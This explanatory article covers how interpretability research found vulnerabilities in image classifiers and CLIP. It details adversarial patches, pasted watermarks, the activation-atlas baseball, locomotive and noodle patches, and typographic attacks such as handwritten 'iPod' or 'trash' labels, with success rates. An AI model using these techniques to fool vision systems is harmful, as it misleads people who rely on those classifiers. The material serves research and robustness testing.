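# Vision-model vulnerabilities first discovered by inspecting internal features

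## What counts as a vulnerability discovered by looking inside a vision model?

An image classifier assigns a label to a picture. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts millions of numbers in the network, called weights, until it labels most pictures correctly, so nobody has to write rules for telling a cat from a car. A trained network can do well on tests and still fail badly on pictures its makers never thought to try. They usually discover such failures from the outside, by giving the network pictures and checking the labels it returns.

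Researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, have a few times found vulnerabilities another way, by noticing something odd among the values inside a vision model and turning it into a picture that fools the model. The best-known cases are a set of image patches devised in 2019 using an activation atlas (a map of a network's internal features) and the attacks with written words that OpenAI described in 2021 after studying neurons in its model CLIP. It is hard to judge how much these discoveries depended on looking inside the models, and doing so requires defining some terms first.

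### From pixels to class scores

A vision model receives a picture as a grid of numbers, the colour values of its pixels, and computes further numbers from them in a series of layers. Each of these further numbers is the activation of a unit, or neuron. In InceptionV1, which won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet contest, a unit takes a weighted sum of activations from the layer before it and replaces a negative total with zero. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced one unit that responds to cars back to earlier units that respond to wheels and windows. Wheels raise the car unit's activation when they are at the bottom of the patch it covers, and windows raise it when they are at the top. The network repeats the calculation for every overlapping patch of the picture, so a single unit yields hundreds of activations per picture. Distill, the online journal that published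 much of this research, put the number of units in InceptionV1 at around 10,000, few enough for a group of people to go through one at a time.

The network finally computes a score, or logit, for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The softmax then turns these scores into percentages that add up to 100. Researchers can estimate how much an activation contributed to a score, which they call attribution. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) calculates this by multiplying the activation by the rate at which the score rises as the activation increases. The estimate is good in InceptionV1's last layer before the scores, where the relationship is linear, but it is an approximation in earlier layers.

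### Finding out what a unit responds to

These numbers are unlabeled. The obvious way to interpret a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most, called its top-activating images. These are real pictures, and there can be plenty of them, but they don't separate what activates the unit from what merely appears alongside it. If every one shows a dog on grass, the unit may respond to the dog or to the grass.

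Feature visualization comes closer to showing what causes a unit to activate. Researchers start with random noise, calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, adjust the pixels to increase it, and repeat until the image strongly excites the unit. Whatever appears in the image is there because it raised the activation. According to *Feature Visualization* (2017), without further constraints this process produces noisy, high-frequency patterns that excite the unit but resemble nothing in real life. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as shifting and rotating the image slightly at every step so that only robust patterns survive.

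An optimised image also tends to show one extreme example of what activates a unit. For one InceptionV1 unit, a single visualisation suggested the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Several images generated to differ from one another all showed fur, but some had no eyes. The top-activating photographs also pointed to fur, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

An internal feature can be represented by a single unit or by a combination of units. A unit can also respond strongly to an image but have little effect on the model's answer. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found that the images that activate a unit most strongly are not always the ones where the model uses it most.

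### How CLIP classifies

CLIP has no fixed list of classes. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. Its two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, turn their inputs into vectors (lists of numbers) of the same size. The researchers trained on 32,768 pairs at a time, adjusting both encoders so that each image's vector pointed in nearly the same direction as its own caption's vector (a high cosine similarity) and away from those of the other captions.

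To classify a photograph afterwards, one writes each candidate class into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", encodes the resulting sentences, and picks the one most similar to the photograph. In the notation of *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), the predicted class for an image $I$ is

$$\arg\max_{c_i}\ \mathrm{sim}(I, \mathrm{template}(c_i))$$

where the $c_i$ are the class names and sim is the cosine similarity of the two encodings. This is zero-shot classification: CLIP needs no training on the classes in question. The best version got 76.2% of ImageNet's test images right, level with the original ResNet-50, a standard network that had learned from 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs.

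### Adversarial examples, patches and spurious features

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a network gets it wrong, usually by a change too small for people to notice. One group printed a plastic turtle in 3D with subtle changes to its surface, and a classifier labelled it a rifle. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, cite the turtle and then drop the requirement of subtlety. Their adversarial patch is a garish sticker that works in almost any scene. To make one, they solved

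$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\right]$$

Here $A$ pastes the patch $p$ into a photograph $x$ at location $l$ after a rotation or rescaling $t$, and $\hat{y}$ is the label the attacker wants. The average runs over many photographs, locations and transformations, so the patch cannot depend on any one background. In their demonstration, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence when the printed sticker was placed beside the banana. They also tested patches of various sizes on 400 test images each, at random positions, and found that a photograph of a real toaster was much less effective than the optimised patches.

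Nobody needed to inspect an internal feature to make this patch. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defences, classes the attack as "white-box", meaning that the attacker has access to the classifier's internals. The attack does need this access, because the optimisation uses the weights to work out which way to change each pixel, but the person running it doesn't need to know what any unit represents. The patch is a useful baseline for the cases that follow, since an attack discovered through interpretability ought to offer something that optimisation alone does not.

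A spurious feature is something that often appears with a class without being part of it, and that the model uses as evidence for the class. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) mentions a model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. A spurious feature needs no attacker to create it, but it becomes a vulnerability once somebody can add it to a scene and get the label they want.

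### Four criteria

A case counts in full as a vulnerability discovered by looking inside when it meets four conditions.

1. Internal evidence came first. Someone examined a unit or a combination of units, and what they saw led them to the input that fails. Without this condition, interpretability would collect the credit for flaws that ordinary testing had already turned up.
2. The flaw was not already known. Finding a fault is much easier when one knows what to look for.
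3. Someone confirmed it on real inputs, such as photographs or edited photographs, and the model's answer changed as predicted. A high activation is not enough, for the reason Achtibat and colleagues give, and neither is an optimised image that resembles nothing a camera would record.
4. Someone could use it deliberately. A classifier that does somewhat worse on blurred photographs has a defect, but blur gives nobody much control over which answer comes out.

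Most disputes concern the order of events. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues built a detector for COVID-19 in chest X-rays on top of PubMedCLIP, a medical relative of CLIP. It reached 88.6% accuracy after adjusting for the unequal class sizes. The X-rays came from two collections, and the detector made no mistakes on one but wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-negative X-rays in the other. The researchers then analyzed which parts of two X-rays made PubMedCLIP treat them as similar. The analysis pointed to text annotations on the images, which they say explains the error rate "a posteriori". By their account, comparing the two collections exposed the failure, so the analysis explained a flaw that was already known. That explanation is valuable because engineers can use it to decide what to remove. However, the analysis used neither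 the labels of the two collections nor the diagnostic task, so someone could have run it first and predicted the failure.

A discovery can also be only partly new. Kauffmann and colleagues found that CLIP judged two pictures of garbage trucks alike partly because of a logo in the corner, and that inserting a logo into every image cut the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%. This was new for CLIP, but they note that earlier work had already reported reliance on logos for garbage trucks in classifiers trained on labelled images.

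The opposite mistake is to treat a strange unit as a flaw in itself. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues describe it as an obstacle to understanding the network, not as evidence that the network confuses cats with cars. They also saw the network spread the signal from a pure car detector over several units that mainly detect dogs. They suggest that this saves space and does little harm, because later layers can tell which of the two is meant as long as dogs and cars rarely appear together. A mixed unit may therefore be harmless. It does suggest a possible vulnerability, which could be tested by, for example, putting both objects in one picture, but this remains a hypothesis until such a test changes the network's label.

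### A borderline case: the horse and the watermark

The most famous discovery of this general kind fits the criteria badly. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes, including "horse". One was a neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns in an image as a long list of statistics and applies a linear rule to them. They did almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. Average precision is a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks the right images above the wrong ones.

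The researchers then computed a heatmap for each prediction using layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backwards through the classifier, dividing the class score among its parts in proportion to what each contributed, until every pixel has a share. The pixels' shares add up to roughly the original score. The relevant pixels were on the horse and its rider for the neural network, but in the bottom left corner of the picture for the Fisher vector classifier. A close look at that corner revealed a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the benchmark had such a tag.

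Mostly the same researchers returned to the case in the 2019 paper, which made it widely known. The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to [the faces of the people who questioned him]. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. They also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier classified the picture as a horse.

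The flaw was new and had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. Anyone could exploit it, since pasting a tag takes no skill. A handful of edited photographs confirm that the trick can work, but there is no figure for how often it does. Lapuschkin and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they take the long delay as clear evidence that analysing a model from its observed behaviour does not work. The benchmark's test photographs carried the same tags as its training photographs, so an accuracy score could never have exposed the model's reliance on them, but covering up parts of the horse pictures and watching how the model's score changed might well have done so.

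The case lacks evidence about an internal feature. The heatmap draws on the classifier's inner workings, but the researchers looked at a picture with some pixels lit up, and they say that computing such an explanation does not require understanding individual neurons. A heatmap shows where the evidence lies, but not what the model found there. Achtibat and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses people's ages from their faces. For three different people, the heatmap marks the region around the eyes. Only an analysis of the units involved distinguishes the reasons: large irises and round eyes for a small child, more visible white of the eye and clearer eyebrows for a young adult, and heavy wrinkles for someone over sixty.

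This hardly mattered for the horses, because the corner held nothing of interest except the tag. The same paper reports another discovery about locations in images, which people had missed when reading heatmaps one by one. Software that sorted the heatmaps into groups showed that the neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added at the edges of the image to make it square. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue sky.

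Both findings show that methods for explaining a model's decisions can uncover unsuspected flaws, but neither counts as a discovery made from internal features. The distinction is narrow because relevance propagation passes through the intermediate units on its way back to the pixels. Achtibat and colleagues record how much relevance each group of units receives and collect images in which that group mattered most to the decision. If someone had used this method to find that a neural network relied on a watermark, and only then pasted the watermark onto a picture of a car, the case would have met all four conditions.

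## How did a map of internal features lead to patches that fool a classifier?

In March 2019, researchers at Google and OpenAI published *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, an article with interactive maps of the features inside InceptionV1. When they compared the features behind two similar classes, they noticed some that looked out of place, including one that resembled a baseball among the features supporting "great white shark". The researchers pasted a small picture of a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top label changed to "great white shark".

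### Building the map

Shan Carter, who wrote most of the article, wanted an overview of a whole layer of the network. He and his colleagues argue that visualising every unit separately would not provide one, because the network rarely uses a unit on its own. They compare units to letters and common combinations of units to words, which give a much better idea of what English can express than letters do.

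There are far too many possible combinations of activations to look at, so Carter and colleagues collected the ones that real photographs produce. They ran a million photographs from ImageNet's training set through the network. At any layer, the activations for one patch of a photograph form a list of perhaps 512 numbers, called an activation vector. The researchers kept one vector per photograph, from a random patch away from the edges.

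They then used UMAP, an algorithm that places vectors on a flat map so that similar ones tend to be close together. They laid a grid over the map, averaged the vectors within each cell, and used feature visualization to generate a picture for each average.

Here feature visualization has to reproduce a whole vector instead of exciting a single unit. If $v$ is the average vector and $h$ is the vector that the generated picture produces, the usual method adjusts the picture to increase the dot product $h \cdot v$, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A picture can score well on this by driving a few units very high. Carter and colleagues therefore maximised

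$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert)^{n}}$$

which is the dot product multiplied $n$ times by the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The extra factor rewards pictures that excite the units in the right proportions.

The map of a layer about halfway through the network has animal heads in one corner. Fur is below them, followed by legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, which blends into beaches and open water. Text, people and fruit have their own regions. Maps of earlier layers mostly show textures and simple patterns, while maps of the last layers show things close to the network's output classes.

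Each cell also carries the name of the class it most supports. To work this out, Carter and colleagues calculated the attribution of each activation vector to every class. For a vector $h_{x,y}$ at position $(x,y)$ in the picture and a class $c$, it is

$$h_{x,y} \cdot \nabla_{h_{x,y}}\, \mathrm{logit}_c$$

The second factor, the gradient, is the rate at which the class score changes as each unit's activation increases. Suppose a vector had only two entries, 3 and 1, and the score for "great white shark" rose by 0.5 per unit of the first and fell by 0.2 per unit of the second. The attribution to that class would be 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.3. The same vector can affect the score more in one picture than in another, so the researchers averaged the attributions of all the vectors in a cell. In early layers these averages are tiny and the class names are fairly arbitrary, since a patch of texture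 is weak evidence for any class without its surroundings.

### Comparing two classes

A map of everything the network represents is overwhelming, and the discoveries came from a reduced version. Carter and colleagues kept only the activations that contributed to one of two chosen classes and arranged them by the difference between the two attributions. In the comparison of "snorkel" and "scuba diver", features that contribute more to "snorkel" are on the left, features that contribute more to "scuba diver" are on the right, and features that contribute about equally to both are near the middle. The vertical position comes from t-SNE, another layout algorithm, which groups similar activations, and it doesn't show which class a feature supports.

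One way to filter activations is to keep only those that support the chosen class more than any other. This shows clearly which features the network associates with the class, but it removes features that mainly support other classes. When comparing two classes, the researchers instead kept every activation that contributed enough to one of them, even if it contributed more to a third. The stricter rule would probably have hidden the baseball, because that feature supports the "baseball" class most.

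### A locomotive, a baseball and some noodles

The "snorkel" side of the first comparison showed clear tubes and some bird-like creatures. The "scuba diver" side showed shark-like creatures and something round, shiny and metallic. This last feature was hard to identify from the picture alone, but it had a strong attribution to "steam locomotive". Carter and colleagues inferred that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognise divers' air tanks. They pasted a picture of a steam locomotive into a photograph that ImageNet labels "snorkel", and the network classified the result as "scuba diver".

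The odd feature for "grey whale" and "great white shark" combined red stitching with white teeth and the pink inside of a mouth. The researchers noticed it while browsing the pictures for the two animals, according to *Shark or Baseball?*, MacSurfer's copy of an article from the magazine Wired. The feature also appeared in the last layer before the class scores, where it contributed to the scores for many kinds of ball, especially baseballs. They tested the network on a photograph of a fin cutting through water, which many people would also find hard to identify. Adding a small baseball in the corner changed the network's top answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark", and enlarging the baseball changed it to "baseball".

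This second switch suggests that one feature supports both classes. Covering up part of the whale would not explain why a larger baseball produces the answer "baseball". If the feature is shared, a small baseball adds some evidence for teeth to a picture otherwise full of sea and fin, so "shark" fits best. With a large one, the evidence for a ball is strong enough to outweigh the evidence from the sea.

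The third comparison was between "frying pan" and "wok". According to OpenAI, most of the differences were expected, such as woks being rounder and deeper, but the wok side also showed something resembling noodles, with a strong attribution to "carbonara". Carter and colleagues pasted noodles into a photograph of a frying pan. This lowered the score for "frying pan" less than the earlier patches had lowered the scores for the original classes. They note that a weaker effect was to be expected because the noodles were closer to the middle of the map. They suspect that the training set had more pictures of noodles in woks than in frying pans.

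The noodle patch exploits a different kind of mistake from the other two. Air tanks are good evidence of a scuba diver, and teeth are reasonable evidence of a shark, but the network's detectors for them also react to locomotives and baseballs. The network detects noodles correctly but uses them as evidence that the pan is a wok, which makes them a spurious feature. OpenAI considers this mistake the most interesting of the three because unfair bias can arise in a similar way. Training on more photographs of noodles in frying pans might fix it, but wouldn't help with the shark mistake.

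### Detectors with two uses

Sharing features between classes is normal. In one middle layer, a group of window features supports "fireboat" and, even more strongly, "streetcar". The network can still separate the two classes because fireboats appear with water and cranes, and streetcars with buildings. Carter and colleagues reserve the term "multi-use" for detectors that react to very different things that happen to look alike.

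Later research has found mixed detectors in many networks besides InceptionV1, which dates from 2014. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, reports that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated. It attributes this partly to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting them overlap. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) found significantly more mixing in a later group of layers than in an earlier one. *VisionLogic* (2025) found features reused across classes both in ResNets, which are convolutional networks like InceptionV1, and in vision transformers, a newer design.

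The locomotive and baseball features are combinations of many units, and the things they mix resemble each other, unlike the single InceptionV1 unit that responds to both cats and cars. *Zoom In* suggested that mixed units do little harm because the things they mix rarely appear together. That rarity may also explain why these features can be exploited. Photographs of baseballs next to whales, or of locomotives under water, must be very rare in ImageNet, so training gave the network no reason to handle the combination that pasting in a baseball or locomotive creates.

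An atlas contains only what the sampled photographs produced, so it does not show such combinations. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that it gives little help in thinking about new mixtures. The person looking at the map has to think of putting a baseball beside a whale. *DUNE* (2026), a method for splitting a mixed unit into its separate concepts, starts by collecting the image regions that activate the unit most strongly. These regions could also give a tester a list of objects to paste.

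### How often the patches worked

Three successful examples could be luck, so the researchers ran a larger test. They used sets of ten patches, each including the one they had already tried, and pasted them into 1,000 photographs of the class under attack. The network switched to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images. With the patch at its most effective size and in the best of the four corners, the rate rose to about 1 in 2. OpenAI reports that noodles in a corner succeeded 45% of the time, and that some patches based on overloaded detectors succeeded up to 93% of the time.

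The lower overall figure better reflects what the discovery achieved. Choosing the best corner for each image gives a patch several chances, which would raise the success rate of almost any patch. An attacker could make that choice only by seeing how the network responds to each attempt.

Every patch also covers part of the photograph, and hiding some of the whale might be enough to change the label. Carter and colleagues therefore compared each attack with a patch of random noise. This is a sensible control for covering, but many ordinary objects might also change the label from grey whale to great white shark, because the two are easy to confuse. Testing patches of other objects, such as teapots and bicycles, would have shown how much of the effect was specific to baseballs. The label changed to "baseball" when the patch was larger, which suggests that the feature did matter, at least in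 that example.

All the photographs came from the training set, so the network had already learned from them with the correct labels. It may well be harder to fool with them than with new photographs, but the test did not measure this, and it covered only one network. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) partly filled both gaps in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. They used an automated search to find natural patches that worked for the same three pairs of classes on a second network, ResNet18, with photographs from outside the training set. They replicated nine earlier attacks in all, and in most cases the search found features similar to the original ones. Since both networks learned from ImageNet, this similarity suggests that the dataset is a source of at least some of these confusions.

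Carter and colleagues acknowledge that optimised adversarial patches work far more reliably than theirs. For many pairs of classes, the map shows nothing to exploit, and some features that look promising on it have no effect when pasted into a photograph. They say a different approach would probably be better for finding such patches systematically. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) tried a simpler method, inspired by the atlas, on Indian and African elephants. The two classes share so many features that the visualizations showed nothing useful to paste.

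ImageNet's 1,000 classes make almost half a million pairs, and the article examines three. It doesn't report how many comparisons were considered before these were chosen. The success rates therefore describe patches already picked out as promising, and they can't be used to estimate how often browsing an atlas leads to a patch that works.

### Does the case meet the four criteria?

The claim that internal evidence came first rests on the researchers' own accounts. They write that the class atlas revealed the patches "before we knew to look for them". Carter said much the same to VentureBeat in *OpenAI and Google detail activation atlases*, and the Wired article's account of browsing the shark pictures is consistent with this. The details still make the claim believable, because it is hard to see why anyone would think of pasting a baseball onto a whale without some hint from inside the network.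 Noodles are easier to guess, because a tester who knew that classifiers rely on context could ask what people cook in a wok.

A more serious doubt is whether the pictures on the map can be trusted. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) found that networks process feature visualizations largely along different paths from natural images, so a picture that looks like a baseball may reveal little about how the network processes a photograph of one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, cites experiments in which feature visualizations gave people no better insight into a model than samples of the data did. Because each cell averages activations, it could also blend those from baseballs and sharks' mouths into a picture of something no single photograph contains. Chris Olah, one of the atlas's creators, raised the general worry himself, telling Wired that in interpretability "maybe you're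 fooling yourself".

These objections matter less because the researchers used the map only to form a guess, which they then tested with ordinary pictures. They also didn't rely on the visualizations alone. The locomotive looked like little more than a shiny round object there, and they identified it using attribution calculated from real photographs. Someone who distrusted the visualizations could have searched for features that support both "scuba diver" and an unrelated class, and would probably have found the same patch.

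The specific confusions meet the second criterion, that nobody already knew of the flaw. Carter told VentureBeat that the team did not know about the link between noodles and woks before seeing it in the atlas. Researchers already knew that classifiers use background and context as evidence, such as the snow behind the huskies, so the wok is a new example of a known weakness. The baseball and the locomotive are more original because they depend on confusions particular to one network's features.

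The patches also pass the third test. They changed the network's answers as predicted on many edited photographs, though not on most. Carter and colleagues did not photograph a real baseball beside a real object, so the case lacks the physical demonstration that Brown and colleagues gave for their toaster sticker.

Anyone could carry out this attack deliberately by pasting a baseball into a picture, and it would look less suspicious than a garish optimised sticker. But the attacker has little freedom, because each patch works between two particular classes. Finding a new patch means going back to the atlas for another comparison, which may not reveal anything to exploit. Olah told Wired that saboteurs were unlikely to bother, since they had easier and subtler methods. The case still meets all four criteria, with the baseball as its strongest example and the noodles as its weakest.

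## How did neurons in CLIP lead to attacks with written words?

The baseball patch worked because stitching happens to resemble teeth. Two years later, several of the same researchers described a broader weakness in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Many of CLIP's units respond both to a thing and to its written name, so CLIP can classify an object by the label stuck on it instead of by the object itself. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) presented both the units and the attack in March 2021, two months after OpenAI announced CLIP. Kahn (2021), in *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they’ve found will surprise you*, quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that the reason for such work is that networks may have "hidden vulnerabilities that are not apparent from testing".

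### Looking through the units

Goh and colleagues focused on RN50x4, a mid-sized CLIP model whose image encoder is an enlarged ResNet-50. For each of the roughly 2,500 units in the encoder's last convolutional layer, they looked at feature visualizations and the images that activated the unit most. They also ran pictures of English words through the encoder and listed the words that activated each unit most. An attacker can use these lists to choose which words to write.

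Ordinary feature visualization works badly on a unit that responds to several kinds of picture. It tends to blend them into nonsense or to show only one. The researchers therefore devised faceted feature visualization, which steers the result towards a theme such as faces, logos, buildings or text. They collected pictures of the theme and trained a linear probe, a simple linear classifier that takes a network's activations as its input, to tell them from ordinary pictures using an early layer. They then adjusted a picture $x$ to maximise

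$$f(g(x)) + w^{T}\big(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the list of early-layer activations, $f$ computes the unit's activation from that list, $w$ holds the probe's weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first term is ordinary feature visualization. In the second, the gradient $\nabla f$ measures how much each early activation affects the unit, so this term rewards only details that both fit the theme and activate the unit. Adding the probe's own score, $w^{T}g(x)$, instead of this term gave much worse pictures.

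The project's best-known example is unit 244, the Spider-Man neuron. It responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comic-book drawings of Spider-Man, and to a picture of the word "spider". OpenAI compared it with a human neuron, reported by neuroscientists in 2005, that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. Goh and colleagues call such units multimodal neurons. For contrast, they show a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to photographed faces but hardly at all to drawn faces or text.

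The researchers classified a sample of 50 units. They judged 76% interpretable and 18% mixed but with recognisable parts, and they could not explain the remaining 6%. The 76% figure is best treated as a rough estimate, because the sample was small (the 95% confidence interval is 64% to 88%) and the people judging the units also proposed the interpretations.

The researchers checked a few units more strictly, though not the ones behind the attacks. For a unit that responds to Donald Trump, they labelled about 650 pictures from across its whole activation range. More than 90% of the pictures that activated it beyond 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The same method showed that looking only at top-activating images can mislead. A unit for East Africa responded most strongly to flags and country names, but at medium strengths, which are far more common, it responded mostly to people's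 ethnicity.

Browsing the units also revealed troubling associations, such as an "immigration" unit that responds to Latin America. OpenAI presented these as warning signs of bias. The researchers went further with the link between objects and words, building inputs to exploit it.

### What CLIP can read

Text is common in the internet pictures that CLIP learned from, and Radford and colleagues had already measured how well CLIP had learned to read. When sentences from film reviews were shown to CLIP as pictures, a linear probe on its activations could tell positive from negative ones with 80.5% accuracy. CLIP was weaker on handwriting. Without extra training, it recognised only 88% of the digits in MNIST, an easy benchmark.

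The units respond to the meaning of words as well as their spelling. When Goh and colleagues compared the activations that different written words produced, the nearest neighbours of "Xbox" included "Gaming", "Nintendo" and "Playstation". A unit for positive feelings responded to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias". The researchers found no case in which the model connected a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning, although it could recognise several of the scripts. Because the units respond to meaning, an attacker may be able to use a word related to the target class instead of its name.

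### From a written word to a class score

Goh and colleagues approximate the score that CLIP gives each candidate class as

$$\mathrm{logit} = \frac{x_{\text{img}}^{T}\, W\, x_{\text{text}}}{\lVert x_{\text{img}}\rVert\,\lVert x_{\text{text}}\rVert}$$

where $x_{\text{img}}$ lists the activations of the image encoder's last-layer units, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the vector for the class name, and $W$ is a fixed table of numbers that connects the two. Once someone has typed in a class name, $W x_{\text{text}}$ is just a list of weights, one per image unit. The score is then a weighted sum of activations, divided by the lengths of the two vectors. A unit with a large positive weight for a class raises that class's score whenever it is active, whatever in the picture activated it.

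OpenAI's example is unit 1330, the finance neuron. It responds to piggy banks and also to three dollar signs in a row. Imagine that the finance unit has a weight of 2 for "piggy bank" and 0 for "dog", while a second unit, which detects dogs, has weights of 0 and 1. A plain photograph of a dog might put the dog unit at 5 and the finance unit at 0, so that "dog" scores 5 and "piggy bank" scores 0. Dollar signs written across the picture raise the finance unit to 4. "Dog" still scores 5, since the dog is still in view, but "piggy bank" now scores 8 and wins. (The division doesn't change the order as long as the two class names have vectors of equal length.)

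The numbers are invented, but CLIP did label a dog a piggy bank with the dollar signs added. Vice's *Ultra sophisticated computer vision defeated by pen and paper* lists a chainsaw, horse chestnuts and vaulted ceilings among the other pictures that CLIP gave the same label when dollar signs were added. In this account, the writing works if it adds more evidence for the wrong class than the object supplies for the right one, even if it hides none of the object.

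The formula omits the attention layer that combines the last layer's activations from every position in the picture, giving some positions more weight than others depending on the picture. The researchers admit that this approximation is "somewhat extreme". They tested it on words for emotions. For each emotion, they artificially raised the activation of the unit with the highest predicted weight while the model processed a blank image, and confirmed that the emotion's score went up.

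If the formula were exact, each unit would always push the encoder's output in one fixed direction, and only the size of the push would vary. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, later imposed this restriction on a larger CLIP model, RN50x16, and its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. Accuracy rose to 70.0% when they allowed each unit four directions, and it recovered completely when they gave each unit a separate direction for each attention head, one of the parallel parts of the attention layer. The formula therefore captures most of a unit's effect on the answer, at least for ordinary photographs.

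It is less certain that unit 1330 causes the "piggy bank" label. Goh and colleagues don't report repeating the attack with the unit switched off, which would have shown whether the attack depends on that unit or on several money-related units together. They also warn against assuming that every concept has its own unit. CLIP can often recognise a photograph of San Francisco, yet they never found a San Francisco neuron. *Dyslexify* traces the flow of written-word information in transformer-based CLIP models to particular attention heads, so the single-unit explanation may not fully apply to those models.

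### From an apple to 1,000 photographs

The best-known demonstration used a Granny Smith apple with a handwritten paper label reading "iPod". *Zero-Shot Image Classification with CLIP*, part of the documentation for the machine-learning toolkit AutoGluon, repeats it with OpenAI's photographs. A CLIP model chooses between "Granny Smith", "iPod", "library", "pizza", "toaster" and "dough". It gives "Granny Smith" 99.9% for the bare apple and "iPod" 97.6% for the labelled one. The list is short, which makes both figures look more decisive than they would with 1,000 classes, and it includes the word on the label.

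To find out how often such attacks succeed, Goh and colleagues automated them on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. They wrote the attack text eight times on each photograph, always in the same font and at the same eight arbitrarily chosen positions. Without added text, the model classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly. An attack succeeded only if the target became the top class, and photographs that the model had already put in that class did not count.

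In one example, the model initially gave a picture of a chihuahua similarly low probabilities for two breeds, 17.5% for "Chihuahua" and 14.3% for "Miniature Pinscher". With "pizza" written across the picture, "pizza" rose to 83.7% and "Chihuahua" dropped to 1.5%. "Pretzel", "broccoli" and "hot dog" also entered the top five, which fits the idea that the word activates units for food in general.

The researchers ran the test with a linear probe trained to recognise the ImageNet classes from CLIP's activations. They took some attack words from neurons and others from the class names.

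| Target class | Added text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The researchers had already picked out these attacks as promising, so the rates are weak evidence of how well an arbitrary word would work. In other respects the test is stricter than the one for the atlas patches, which used training photographs and pairs of similar classes. Covering part of an arbitrary photograph will rarely produce "waste container" out of 1,000 possible answers. Nobody tuned the eight positions, so an attacker who did could probably do better.

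The finance neuron illustrates the mechanism most clearly, but the attack based on it was the weakest of these four. "Trash" worked far better, even though it isn't the name of the target class. Attacks with "trash", "meow" and dollar signs had already used text that doesn't exactly match the target class, although *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* describes typographic attacks as having used only exact matches.

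### A flaw, or a fair answer to an ambiguous question?

"A photo of an iPod" is a poor description of an apple with a paper label, but it is the only caption offered that mentions the word written on the label. Labels are also usually accurate. Within days of the announcement, Fort, in *Pixels still beat text*, pasted handwritten class names onto CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. With the correct name on every picture, CLIP's accuracy on 10,000 pictures rose from 87.37% to 100%. Wrong names usually changed its answer to the written name. Fort concluded that the label shouldn't be viewed as a traditional adversarial attack.

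In *Language-biased image classification*, Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022) tested how much the ambiguity matters by placing each of 150 words, in red letters, on each of 274 pictures and counting how often CLIP's label changed. When both the word and the possible answers were specific categories such as "dog", the label changed 74% of the time with the standard caption, "a photo of a [label]". Using "a text that says X" raised the rate to 88%. A caption that specified the picture, "a red word label over a picture of a X", lowered it only to 66%. With a caption that quoted the written word and described what was behind it, 35% of the labels still changed.

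So the wording of the caption explains part of the effect but leaves much of it unexplained. The linear-probe results are even harder to attribute to ambiguity, because a probe doesn't use captions. It learned each class from labelled photographs, yet it classified more than 90% of pictures as "waste container" when the word "trash" was on them.

### Do the word and the thing share a representation?

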